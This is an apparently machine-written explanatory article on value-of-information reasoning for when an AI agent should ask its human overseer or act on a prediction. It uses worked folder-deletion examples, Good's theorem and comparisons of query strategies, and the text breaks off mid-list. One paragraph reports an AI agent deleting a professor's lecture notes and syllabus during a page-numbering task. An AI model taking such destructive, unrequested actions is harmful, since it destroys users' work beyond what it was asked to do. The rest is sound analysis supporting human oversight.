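# Value of information and the choice between asking a human and acting on a prediction

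## Asking the overseer or predicting the answer

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone by taking its own actions, such as editing files, sending messages or steering a vehicle. Its overseer is the human whose wishes it ought to serve and whom it can ask. Overseers rarely spell out everything they want, so the agent often has to choose between asking the overseer before it acts (a query) and acting on a prediction of what the overseer would say. A query takes up the overseer's time and delays the work, while a wrong prediction can do damage. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, analyzes this choice using the value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect to do by hearing an answer first than by acting now.

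OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". The wording allows this, but the assistant has misunderstood what the user wants. To guard against such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", though most of the difficulty is in deciding when asking is appropriate.

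### Three options and one folder

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked through a version of this choice. The program, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment by itself.

An agent that is unsure what its overseer wants can nearly always refrain from acting, ask first, or act on its best guess. Refraining is easy to forget, but when it turns out to be a mistake, it is often the least harmful one.

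Suppose an agent is tidying a shared drive and comes to a folder that looks abandoned. It may delete the folder, leave it, or ask. The payoffs of the two options that involve no question are these:

| | Overseer wants the folder gone | Overseer wants the folder kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | +10 | −100 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

Asking costs 2, whatever the answer turns out to be.

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is from the overseer's point of view. Only the differences between payoffs matter. The units can be minutes of the overseer's time. For example, a tidier drive saves ten minutes, rebuilding a lost folder takes a hundred, and reading and answering a question takes two.

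The agent does not know which column of the table applies. Let $p$ be its probability, in the sense of degree of belief, that the overseer wants the folder gone. If the overseer has a definite wish, nothing about the folder is random, and $p$ measures only how strongly the agent's evidence suggests that the overseer wants it gone. Two agents with different evidence can therefore have different values of $p$ for the same folder without either having made a mistake.

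The expected payoff of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For deleting without asking it is

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100.$$

Leaving the folder has an expected payoff of 0 whatever $p$ is, so deleting it is better only when $p$ is above $100/110$, or about 0.91. If an agent can only delete the folder or leave it, it should leave it even when it is 90% sure the overseer wants it gone, because deleting then earns $9 - 10 = -1$ on average.

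The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the stakes. If doing nothing is worth 0, a correct action gains $G$ and a mistaken one loses $L$, the break-even probability is $L/(G+L)$. Horvitz derived the same threshold for LookOut from four payoffs, one for each combination of acting or not acting when the user does or does not want the service, and noted that the threshold changes with circumstances. An unwanted calendar window bothers a user more when they are deep in another task, so the program should be more confident before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't arrive, so the threshold is lower.

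The decision about the folder depends mostly on whether anyone can recover it. The figure of −100 assumes that deletion is permanent. If a backup cut the loss to 10, the break-even point would fall from 0.91 to 0.5. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, described a case from the autumn of 2026 in which the files were recoverable. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was given a page-numbering task by William Baude of the University of Chicago and deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. The files were restored through Dropbox, a cloud storage service. Claude made a mistake in carrying out the task rather than misjudging what Baude wanted, so the case is poor evidence about when agents should ask, though it is better evidence about the value of backups.

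When the overseer can easily correct a mistake, the agent can learn what the overseer wants by acting instead of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its account of the problem. The agent acts, the user accepts or corrects the result, and the correction gives the agent information about what the user wanted. The folder example deliberately rules out this option.

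### Where the probability comes from

An agent arrives at $p$ by starting from an initial probability and revising it as evidence comes in. The standard method is Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies the current probability of each possibility by the probability of the new evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Say the agent starts at 0.5 and notices that nobody has opened the folder for two years. Say also that this holds for 80% of the folders the overseer wants gone and for 20% of those the overseer wants kept. Then

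$$p = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

When $p$ is 0.8, deleting has an expected payoff of −12. Next the agent sees that the folder's name begins with "tmp", and names like that are three times as common among unwanted folders as among wanted ones. The odds that the folder is unwanted rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, which puts $p$ at about 0.92. Deleting without asking now looks slightly better than leaving the folder alone.

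The second step assumed that the two clues are independent within each kind of folder, so that folders with temporary-looking names are no more likely than others of the same kind to have lain untouched. This may well be false. If people routinely abandon temporary folders, the name adds little to what the agent already learned from the date, and the right figure stays close to 0.8. The agent then deletes the folder at an expected loss of about 12, even though its arithmetic was correct.

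From its beliefs about what the overseer wants, the agent can work out a predicted answer, meaning a probability distribution over what the overseer would say if asked. In the folder example the two nearly coincide. If the question is "do you want this folder gone?" and the overseer always answers correctly, the predicted answer is "yes" with probability $p$. With richer wishes and less direct questions they come apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general recipe for an agent that holds a set of hypotheses $\theta$ about what the user wants, each with probability $b(\theta)$. The probability of hearing answer $y$ to question $q$ is

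$$p(y \mid q) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid q, \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

A system can predict a person's answer by working out how someone with the wishes described by each hypothesis would reply, then averaging the replies, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is. For example, a travel agent program that thinks its client probably cares about price, but might care more about avoiding a stopover, can use this method to predict the reply to "would you pay 80 more to fly direct?"

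In agents that run on large language models, the model supplies most of these numbers. Dong and colleagues prompt it for a probability for each hypothesis and an estimate of how a user with given wishes would respond. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model propose hypotheses about the user's intent in ordinary language, then score how well each one fits the conversation so far. They use these scores rather than the probabilities a language model assigns to pieces of text, which often shift with things that don't affect meaning, such as typos and length. Both methods follow the outline of Bayesian updating, but they use a language model's judgement in place of measured frequencies, like the 80% and 20% above, which a textbook example can stipulate.

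### Always asking and never asking

If the agent asked about everything, it would seldom misjudge what the overseer wants. But each question has a query cost, which measures the overseer's time and attention and the delay in the same units as the payoffs. On a drive with 1,000 folders, asking about every folder would have a total query cost of 2,000, equal to the loss from wrongly deleting twenty of them. Many of the questions would be unnecessary, such as whether to keep this morning's budget. With enough questions, the overseer would do better to tidy the drive themselves.

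An overseer's limited attention is also why the agent has to ask at all. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues consider an agent whose human operator has told it only part of what it needs to know. The operator could in principle volunteer the rest at the right moments, but fatigue, distraction and other duties get in the way. So the agent must judge for itself when it risks a decision that would surprise and disappoint the operator, and if it asks, it interrupts someone who is already tired and busy.

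Never asking fails for a different reason. Some of what the overseer wants is not in the agent's evidence, and making the agent more capable doesn't change this. Dong and colleagues use the request "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and how the traveller feels about layovers. An agent that may not ask has to guess at these or do nothing. On the shared drive, it would leave every folder with $p$ below 0.91 in place, including all the folders at 0.85. If the agent's probabilities are sound, the overseer would have been glad to have most of those removed.

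The same researchers tried both policies on language models. One of their tasks is a guessing game in which the agent must identify an animal among 100, or a patient's disease among 15. An agent that never asked was almost never right. The agent starts with very little information, so this game is close to the worst case for never asking, and that policy became competitive again when the penalty for each question was very large. The researchers also ran agents that asked the same number of questions in every case. Net payoff rose with the first few questions, then fell as the penalty for asking more exceeded the benefit. The best number varied with the task and the size of the penalty, which is a fair argument against fixing it in advance.

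An agent that never asks can also learn from its mistakes, which works for a calendar program. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* why this fails when mistakes are irreparable. Most learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee try more or less every behaviour and keep what turns out well. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell whether an untried action is excellent or disastrous without taking it. If the agent can consult a human, it can find out that an action is dangerous without performing it.

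Plaut and colleagues also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that its query rate, the share of decisions on which it asks, falls towards zero the longer it works. This is reasonable only if an answer about one case carries over to others, and they assume that what the human would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For example, an overseer who wants last year's conference folder deleted probably wants the one from the year before deleted too.

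### Where the choice comes up

Coding assistants face this choice whenever a request leaves out a detail that the code must specify, and many also ask permission before running a command. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects models that work as agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. It also expects them to favour reversible steps and balance this against finishing the job quickly, but the document does not quantify that trade-off.

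In robotics the overseer is usually an operator. Cohn and colleagues consider machines such as a robotic vehicle, which nobody can watch all the time, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include household tasks that an agent must plan around a resident's preferences. In research on safe learning, agents defer to a mentor, a human whose choices count as the standard to match. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent follows its own policy in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks the mentor in all others. Users, operators and mentors are all overseers in the sense used for the shared drive, but they differ in how much they know and how much an interruption disrupts them.

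### Whether the agent can trust its own probability

The calculations for the folder all took $p$ as given. The break-even point of 0.91 is useful only if the agent's stated probabilities are reliable. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated agent gives 90% to many cases, nine in ten of them come true. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together, so it cannot be assessed from a single folder. A calibrated agent can also be uninformative. If the overseer wants half the folders on the drive deleted, an agent that says 0.5 about each of them is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify which ones to delete.

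The first question is which rule for asking serves the overseer best if $p$ can be trusted. The break-even point does not settle this, because it only compares deleting with leaving and omits asking, which carries a loss of 2. The second question is how well that rule works if $p$ cannot be trusted. The overseer can correct a bad estimate if asked, but the agent uses that same estimate to decide whether to ask. If it wrongly puts $p$ at 0.999, it calculates almost no gain from asking and deletes the folder.

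## The value-of-information rule

Asking about the folder is a third option, and the agent can compare its expected payoff with those of deleting the folder and leaving it. We assume for now that the overseer always answers correctly. If the overseer wants the folder gone, the agent deletes it and earns 10. Otherwise, the agent leaves it and earns 0. The agent expects to hear "delete it" with probability $p$, so asking first has an expected payoff of $10p$ before subtracting the query cost.

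At $p = 0.95$, the expected payoff of deciding after hearing the answer is 9.5, and the expected payoff of deleting without asking is $110 \times 0.95 - 100 = 4.5$. The answer is therefore worth 5.0. Asking subtracts only 2 from the payoff, so the agent should ask. At $p = 0.99$, the two expected payoffs are 9.9 and 8.9, so the answer is worth only 1.0 and the agent should delete the folder without asking.

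Below the break-even point of 0.91, an agent that could not ask would leave the folder and earn 0. The value of the answer there is the whole $10p$. Above the break-even point it is $10p - (110p - 100)$, which simplifies to $100(1-p)$:

$$\text{value of a correct answer} = \begin{cases} 10p & \text{if } p \le 0.91 \\ 100(1-p) & \text{if } p > 0.91 \end{cases}$$

The first line exceeds 2 when $p$ is above 0.2, and the second when $p$ is below 0.98. The agent should therefore ask whenever $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.98.

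### Why the range is lopsided

Each line of the formula multiplies the probability that the agent's default action is wrong by the loss from that mistake. The default action is whatever the agent would do if it could not ask. If the probability that the overseer wants the folder gone is below 0.91, the agent would leave it, at the risk of keeping something useless and forgoing a gain of 10. Above 0.91 it would delete the folder, at the risk of destroying something the overseer wanted and losing 100. Because a wrong deletion loses ten times as much, even a small chance of one justifies a question. The asking range extends 0.71 below the break-even point and only 0.07 above it, but that still includes folders the agent is 97% sure the overseer wants gone.

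Counting confirms the end points. Among 100 folders at $p = 0.98$, the overseer wants to keep two. Deleting all 100 without asking loses 200 on those two, which equals the total penalty for asking 100 questions. Among 100 folders at $p = 0.2$, twenty are unwanted, and leaving them in place forgoes 200, which again equals the penalty for 100 questions.

In terms of the gain $G$, the loss $L$ and a query cost $c$, the agent should ask when

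$$\frac{c}{G} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

The range is empty if the question costs more than $GL/(G+L)$, which is the value of a correct answer at the break-even point, where it is highest. For the folder this is about 9.1. Changing one number at a time moves the range as follows:

| Situation | $G$ | $L$ | $c$ | Break-even point | Agent asks between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original folder | 10 | 100 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
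| A backup exists | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| The folder may hold irreplaceable records | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.20 and 0.998 |
| The drive is nearly full | 50 | 100 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.04 and 0.98 |
| The overseer is in a meeting | 10 | 100 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.80 and 0.92 |

The lower end depends only on the gain and the query cost. Making a wrong deletion ten times as bad does not lead the agent to ask about a folder at $p = 0.15$, because it was going to leave that folder alone anyway. The higher stakes raise the upper end, so the agent should delete without asking only if it is at least 99.8% sure. A backup lowers the upper end, so the agent can delete without asking once it is 80% sure. If there is a backup and the overseer is in a meeting, the agent should never ask, because the answer is worth at most 5 and the query cost is 8.

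The rule also does better than always asking or never asking. Suppose the shared drive has 500 folders at $p = 0.1$, 300 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. An agent that follows the rule leaves the first group, asks about the second and deletes the third, for an expected total of 3,880 after deducting for queries. Always asking yields 3,180 and never asking yields 1,780. The payoffs and the mix of folders determine the rule's query rate, here 30%, so nobody has to choose it.

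### The general formula

Most decisions involve more than two actions and more than two possible wishes. As before, $b(\theta)$ is the agent's probability for hypothesis $\theta$. Let $u(a, \theta)$ be the payoff of action $a$ if that hypothesis is true. The best the agent can expect without asking is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, u(a, \theta).$$

If the agent asks question $q$ and hears answer $y$, it updates $b$ to a new distribution $b_y$ and picks the action that is best under that distribution, which is worth $V(b_y)$. It doesn't yet know which answer it will get, so it averages over the answers using the predicted answer $p(y \mid q)$:

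$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The rule is to ask when $\text{VOI}(q)$ is greater than $c$. The agent needs a predicted answer even when it decides to ask, because it cannot estimate the value of a reply without some idea of which replies are likely.

Statisticians used this calculation well before anyone applied it to AI agents. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed it for business decisions such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts, when the buyer can test a sample first. For each possible test result, they calculate how much the buyer would gain by switching from the earlier choice to the one that now looks best. A result that leaves the choice unchanged has a value of zero. Averaging these gains over the possible results gives the value of the test, and subtracting its cost gives what they call the expected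 net gain of sampling.

An agent that subtracts a fixed query cost assumes that this cost adds to the other payoffs without changing them. The assumption fails if waiting for a reply changes what the actions are worth. For example, when an agent is booking a flight, the cheap seat may be gone by the time the traveller answers, and the agent then has to calculate $V(b_y)$ with the later prices.

### Perfect and imperfect information

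Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguish the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from the expected value of sample information (EVSI). EVPI is the decision maker's average gain from learning the true state of affairs. EVSI is the average gain from a real test, which usually leaves some doubt. The figures for the folder so far are EVPI, because a correct answer to "do you want this folder gone?" settles everything that matters to the decision.

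Many questions settle less than that. Suppose the agent asks whether the project that the folder belongs to has finished. The overseer answers truthfully, and the answer is "yes" for 90% of the folders they want gone and for 30% of those they want kept. At $p = 0.8$ a "yes" raises the probability to 0.92, just enough to justify deletion, and a "no" lowers it to 0.36. The agent that deletes after a "yes" can expect

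$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 100 = 7.2 - 6 = 1.2,$$

compared with 0 for leaving the folder. So the EVSI is 1.2, while the EVPI at the same $p$ is 8. If either question costs 2, the agent should ask the direct one and skip the one about the project.

The question about the project is useful only if at least one reply would change what the agent does. At $p = 0.5$, a "yes" would raise the probability to 0.75 and a "no" would lower it to about 0.13, but the agent would leave the folder in both cases, so the question has no value. It also has no value at $p = 0.99$, because the agent would delete the folder even after a "no". An overseer who sometimes gives a wrong answer also makes the information imperfect.

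EVPI is much easier to calculate than EVSI, and no question about the same uncertainty can be worth more than EVPI. Howard used this limit in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The most that a decision maker should pay the clairvoyant is an upper limit on the value of any real investigation of that quantity. An agent can therefore dismiss many questions with little computation. If even a perfect answer would be worth less than the query cost, the agent need not model how the overseer would phrase the reply.

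His example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest competing bid will be. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the competing bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96, and knowing the competing bid would add 27/96. Knowing the competing bid is worth much more, though its range is only twice as wide, because the company could then win whenever it wanted by bidding just below that figure. Knowing its own cost doesn't help it predict whether it will win. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate values combined, which is one reason valuing questions one at a time can go wrong.

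Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built the rule into a language-model assistant. It samples several possible questions and actions, simulates the user's replies, and asks only if the best question is worth more than acting at once, after subtracting a penalty for asking. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. The satisfaction rate includes no penalty for asking, so this difference probably reflects how well the two systems chose their questions and used the answers. Another language model played the user, so the test provides evidence about accuracy but not about how much real people mind being asked.

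### Why free information cannot hurt on average

If asking a question takes no time or other resources, the agent should never expect to do worse by asking, because it can ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway. The formal proof takes four steps.

1. For any fixed action, the expected payoff $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, u(a,\theta)$ is linear in the agent's probabilities. For deletion it is the straight line $110p - 100$, and for leaving the folder it is the flat line at 0.

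2. $V(b)$ is the highest of these linear functions at each point, which makes it convex: a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. To see why, let $b$ be a mixture of two distributions, $\lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda) b_2$. The best action at $b$ earns $\lambda$ times what it would earn at $b_1$ plus $(1-\lambda)$ times what it would earn at $b_2$. It can't do better at $b_1$ than $V(b_1)$, or better at $b_2$ than $V(b_2)$, so $V(b) \le \lambda V(b_1) + (1-\lambda) V(b_2)$.

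3. The updated probabilities average out to the current ones: $\sum_y p(y \mid q)\, b_y = b$. In the question about the project, 78% of replies would move $p$ from 0.8 up to 0.92 and 22% would move it down to 0.36, and the weighted average is 0.8 again.

4. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, states that the average value of a convex function is at least as great as its value at the average. Applied to $V$, this gives

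$$\sum_y p(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) \;\ge\; V\Big(\sum_y p(y \mid q)\, b_y\Big) = V(b),$$

so $\text{VOI}(q)$ is never negative. It is zero when some single action is best after every possible reply.

For the folder, the graph of $V$ is flat at 0 until $p$ reaches 0.91, then rises to 10 at $p = 1$. A perfect answer moves $p$ to 0 or 1, so the expected payoff after it lies on the straight line joining the ends of the graph. The value of the answer is the gap between that line and the graph, and the gap is widest at the bend. An imperfect answer moves $p$ to one of two less extreme points, so the line joining them is lower, and if both points are on the flat part there is no gap. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws this picture for an experiment with two possible results and reproduces a similar diagram that Frank Ramsey drew in the 1920s.

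The result is usually credited to I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer's challenge was that if probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, then a horse's probability of winning given a little evidence is just as correct as its probability given a lot, so it is unclear why anyone should bet using the latter. Good replied that someone who maximizes expected payoff will want the extra evidence whenever it is free. Savage had already proved a version of the result in 1954, and Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Good also acknowledged a debt to Raiffa and Schlaifer.

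The guarantee is about expected payoff, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. A particular reply can still do harm. If the agent at $p = 0.8$ asks about the project, there is a 6% chance that it hears "yes" and deletes a folder that the overseer wanted and that it would have left alone without asking. The proof shows only that the agent should expect the gains to outweigh such cases. It holds even for an agent whose probabilities are badly wrong, so a free question will still look harmless to that agent.

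### What the proof assumes

Skyrms sets out the premises that Good left implicit. One is that asking changes nothing except the agent's information. He illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello tests whether a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match. Questions to an overseer can have side effects too. If the agent asks, in a channel that the whole team reads, whether it may delete a folder called "redundancies, draft 3", it reveals that layoffs may be planned, and this will matter far more than the answer. The agent can include a side effect in the query cost only if it foresees that effect.

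The proof also assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule, will then choose the best action, and is certain of both. Suppose instead that an agent at $p = 0.5$ knows it will treat a "yes" about the project as conclusive. It would then delete the folder after every "yes", for an expected payoff of

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 100 = -10.5.$$

By its own present estimate, the agent does better not to ask, even when asking is free. Step 3 of the proof fails here because this agent's future probabilities average 0.65 rather than 0.5. Neth argues more generally in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information if it is merely uncertain whether it will update correctly.

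This premise deserves more attention in AI agents than it usually gets. When an assistant relies on a language model's judgement instead of measured frequencies, its designers can't be sure how far it departs from Bayes' rule. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking a question in their system is never worth less than acting at once, provided the assistant compares enough candidate actions. This condition rules out errors from considering too few actions, but not errors from misreading the reply.

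Other premises can be relaxed. In the formula, the agent learns the reply for certain, but an overseer may mumble or write something ambiguous. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to such evidence, representing it by how much more likely it is under some hypotheses than under others. Skyrms shows that the agent need not even be able to describe the evidence. The theorem still holds as long as the agent trusts its future self, meaning that its current probability for a claim, conditional on its later probability for that claim being 0.7, is also 0.7.

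### Objections from other theories of choice

Good's theorem assumes that a rational agent maximizes expected payoff, with probabilities that do not depend on which action it chooses. Some philosophers reject one or more of these assumptions, and free information can then look unattractive.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent takes it, even if the action doesn't cause the good outcome. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A visible box holds \$1,000, and a closed box holds \$1,000,000 if a fairly reliable psychological test predicted that the chooser would take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms adds a free look inside the closed box. An evidential decision theorist would refuse it, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box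 is empty. A similar problem arises with the folder only if the agent's own choice is evidence about what the overseer wants.

A different objection comes from theories that allow extra caution about bad outcomes. Many people prefer a certain \$1,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1,000, a 10% chance of \$2,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of \$2,000 to an 11% chance of \$1,000. No assignment of values to the amounts of money makes both preferences maximize expected value, but Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility permits both. It starts from the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use the square of the probability as their main example and explain why agents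 of this kind sometimes avoid free evidence.

The folder can show the same effect. Let $p$ be 0.5, and suppose that a free question gets a "yes" for every folder the overseer wants gone and for 4% of those they want kept. An agent that maximizes expected payoff would ask, since the answer is worth $5 - 2 = 3$. For an agent that squares the probabilities, deleting after a "yes" is worth about 1.7, so that is what it would do. Viewed from before the question, however, the plan of asking and deleting after a "yes" is worth

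$$-100 + 0.98^2 \times 100 + 0.5^2 \times 10 \approx -1.5,$$

which is worse than leaving the folder. The agent foresees that it would delete after a "yes", and so it prefers not to ask.

One reply is that the agent should choose a plan before asking and then stick to it. One available plan is to ask and then leave the folder whatever the answer, so being able to ask can never make things worse. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that this rescues the result, though "somewhat trivially". Pettigrew and Briggs argue instead that only agents who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak rejects their arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, and the dispute remains open.

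The theorem may also fail when the agent's belief is a range of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.9, rather than a single number. Some evidence widens the range whichever way it turns out, and a cautious agent might then abandon an action that it currently thinks best. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) argue that whether free evidence can be bad for such agents depends on how they should make sequences of decisions. They prefer theories that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to.

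An agent that is more cautious, or that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one, still has no reason to refuse a free answer that is certain to be correct and settles the matter. With such an answer, the agent earns 10 if the overseer wants the folder gone and 0 if not, and neither deleting nor leaving the folder without asking does better in either case. The asking range from 0.2 to 0.98 does depend on the agent maximizing expected payoff, because a more cautious agent would weigh the payoff lost by asking against the risk differently.

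## Uncertainty that matters to the decision and uncertainty that does not

To use the value-of-information rule, an agent needs a payoff for every combination of action and wish. Many designers leave the payoffs out and go by the agent's uncertainty alone. Their agent may ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, such as 90%, or it may pick the question with the largest information gain, which is the expected fall in its entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the possibilities. For the folder, in bits, it is

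$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is 0 when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5. A correct answer removes all the entropy, so the information gain from asking about the folder is $H(p)$. The value of the answer, however, is highest at the break-even point, where $p$ is 0.91.

| $p$ | Information gain (bits) | Value of a correct answer | Value minus query cost |
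|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.97 | 0.19 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Entropy is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, but the answer is worth nine times as much at 0.9. The agent would leave the folder in both cases if it could not ask, which is probably what the overseer wants at 0.1 but probably not at 0.9. No entropy cutoff can reproduce the value rule here. A cutoff low enough to include the folder at 0.97, which has 0.19 bits, would also include the folder at 0.1, where the answer is not valuable enough to justify asking.

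The same thing happens with the less direct question of whether the project has finished. At $p = 0.5$, asking it removes 0.30 bits of uncertainty on average but is worth nothing, because the agent would leave the folder in place after either reply. At $p = 0.8$, asking it removes only 0.21 bits on average but is worth 1.2.

An agent can also be very uncertain about things that don't affect the task. Suppose it thinks the overseer is equally likely to prefer any of eight naming schemes for archived files. Asking which one would yield 3 bits of information, far more than any question about deleting the folder, so an agent that maximizes information gain would ask about names even if it had no files to rename.

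Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value-of-information formula becomes information gain if the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the truth. Information gain would therefore be the right measure for an agent whose whole task was to report probabilities, such as a weather forecaster. The agent on the shared drive has to decide whether to delete folders or leave them, and its payoffs are nothing like a logarithm.

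### When a confidence threshold is enough

If an agent makes only one kind of decision, with fixed payoffs, a fixed query cost and correct answers, the ends of its asking range never move. The designer can then calculate them once and write them down as thresholds. The agent should act without asking when the probability that its action is right is at least

$$1 - \frac{c}{\text{loss if the action is wrong}}.$$

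The confidence threshold is $1 - 2/100 = 0.98$ for deleting the folder and $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$ for leaving it. An agent that uses these two thresholds follows the value rule exactly. If a backup makes both mistakes equally bad, both thresholds are 0.8. The common rule of asking below a single level of confidence is therefore correct when all mistakes are equally bad.

On a real drive, a wrong deletion loses more for some folders than for others, so a single confidence threshold leads to mistakes. Suppose the agent deletes any folder that it is at least 90% sure the overseer wants gone. It would delete a folder at $p = 0.95$ that may hold irreplaceable records, where a wrong deletion loses 1,000. Deleting that folder has an expected payoff of −40.5, compared with 7.5 for asking first. The same agent would ask about a backed-up folder at $p = 0.85$, although the answer is worth 1.5 and the query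 cost is 2. Raising the threshold would lead to more of these unnecessary questions, and lowering it would let the agent delete irreplaceable records at even lower confidence. An unnecessary question can never lose more than the query cost, while deleting without asking can lose much more.

### Uncertainty about what to do

One solution is to measure the agent's uncertainty about what to do instead of its uncertainty about what the overseer wants. Uncertainty about the naming schemes then no longer counts, because they don't affect what the agent is about to do. *CLAIM* (2026) takes roughly this approach to clarifying ambiguous questions. Several language models answer the user's question before and after a simulated clarification. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, computes the entropy of the groups, and selects the clarifying question that reduces it most. A clarification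 that doesn't change the answers therefore adds nothing to a question's score. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) still uses information gain as its criterion, but likewise ties it to later tool use.

This measure still ignores the stakes. A question that prevents a trivial error scores the same as one that prevents a disaster if both reduce the entropy equally. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, measured how much worse an agent performs when it chooses questions this way. Their agent knows how its environment works but not what its human operator values. It can ask which action the operator would take in any situation, including situations it may never reach. After each reply, the agent assigns more probability to the values under which that action would be a good choice.

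They compared two ways of picking the question. Active Sampling, an earlier method by Lopes, Melo and Montesano, asks about the situation in which the agent is least certain what the operator would do. Expected myopic gain is a version of the value rule. For each possible reply, the agent works out the plan it would then follow and how much better that plan is than its present one, using the updated probabilities to judge both. It averages these improvements over the replies and asks the question with the highest average.

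The simpler test used a grid of 441 squares with two special regions, each of which could attract or repel the operator. The agent started with 2,500 possibilities for where the regions were and whether each attracted or repelled. Cohn and colleagues varied the weight the agent gave to later rewards and measured how far its plan fell short of the operator's. When only the next few steps mattered, Active Sampling did about as well as picking questions at random, because it led the agent to ask about distant squares as readily as nearby ones. With the value method, the agent asked about squares near the start. When the distant future mattered almost as much as the present, the agent using the value method asked about the best region to settle in and ignored small losses on the way there.

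Active Sampling did better than the value method in one intermediate setting, after four and five questions. The value method picks the best single question to ask next, but repeating this may not produce the best series of questions. Neither method plans ahead, so either can do better over several questions.

The other test was a simulated highway, where the agent had to learn how much the operator minded collisions, tailgating and trailing other cars. The value method did better choosing from 16 random questions than Active Sampling did choosing from 1,024. But Active Sampling could evaluate a question about 200 times as fast, so it did better when the agent had less than about three seconds to choose. Combining the two also worked well. Active Sampling ranked 16 candidates, and the value method evaluated them in that order until time ran out. This seems a sensible way to use uncertainty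 measures in general, because they are quick to compute and can rule out questions whose answers the agent already knows.

Entropy-based methods are less helpful for deciding whether to ask at all than for choosing which question to ask. Active Sampling, for example, ranks questions by entropy, but the query cost is measured in units of payoff. Cohn and colleagues point out that an agent using it has no clear way to tell when even the top question isn't worth the operator's time.

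### Estimating the value with a language model

The agent on the grid had an explicit list of everything the operator might value, but a request to book a flight to London comes without one. Dong and colleagues use a language model to fill in the missing numbers, and their agent follows these steps at each turn.

1. The model gives a probability for each hypothesis about what the user wants.
2. It proposes a few questions that have a fixed set of replies, such as yes or no.
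3. For each question, it estimates how a user with each possible wish would reply. Averaging over the hypotheses gives the predicted answer.
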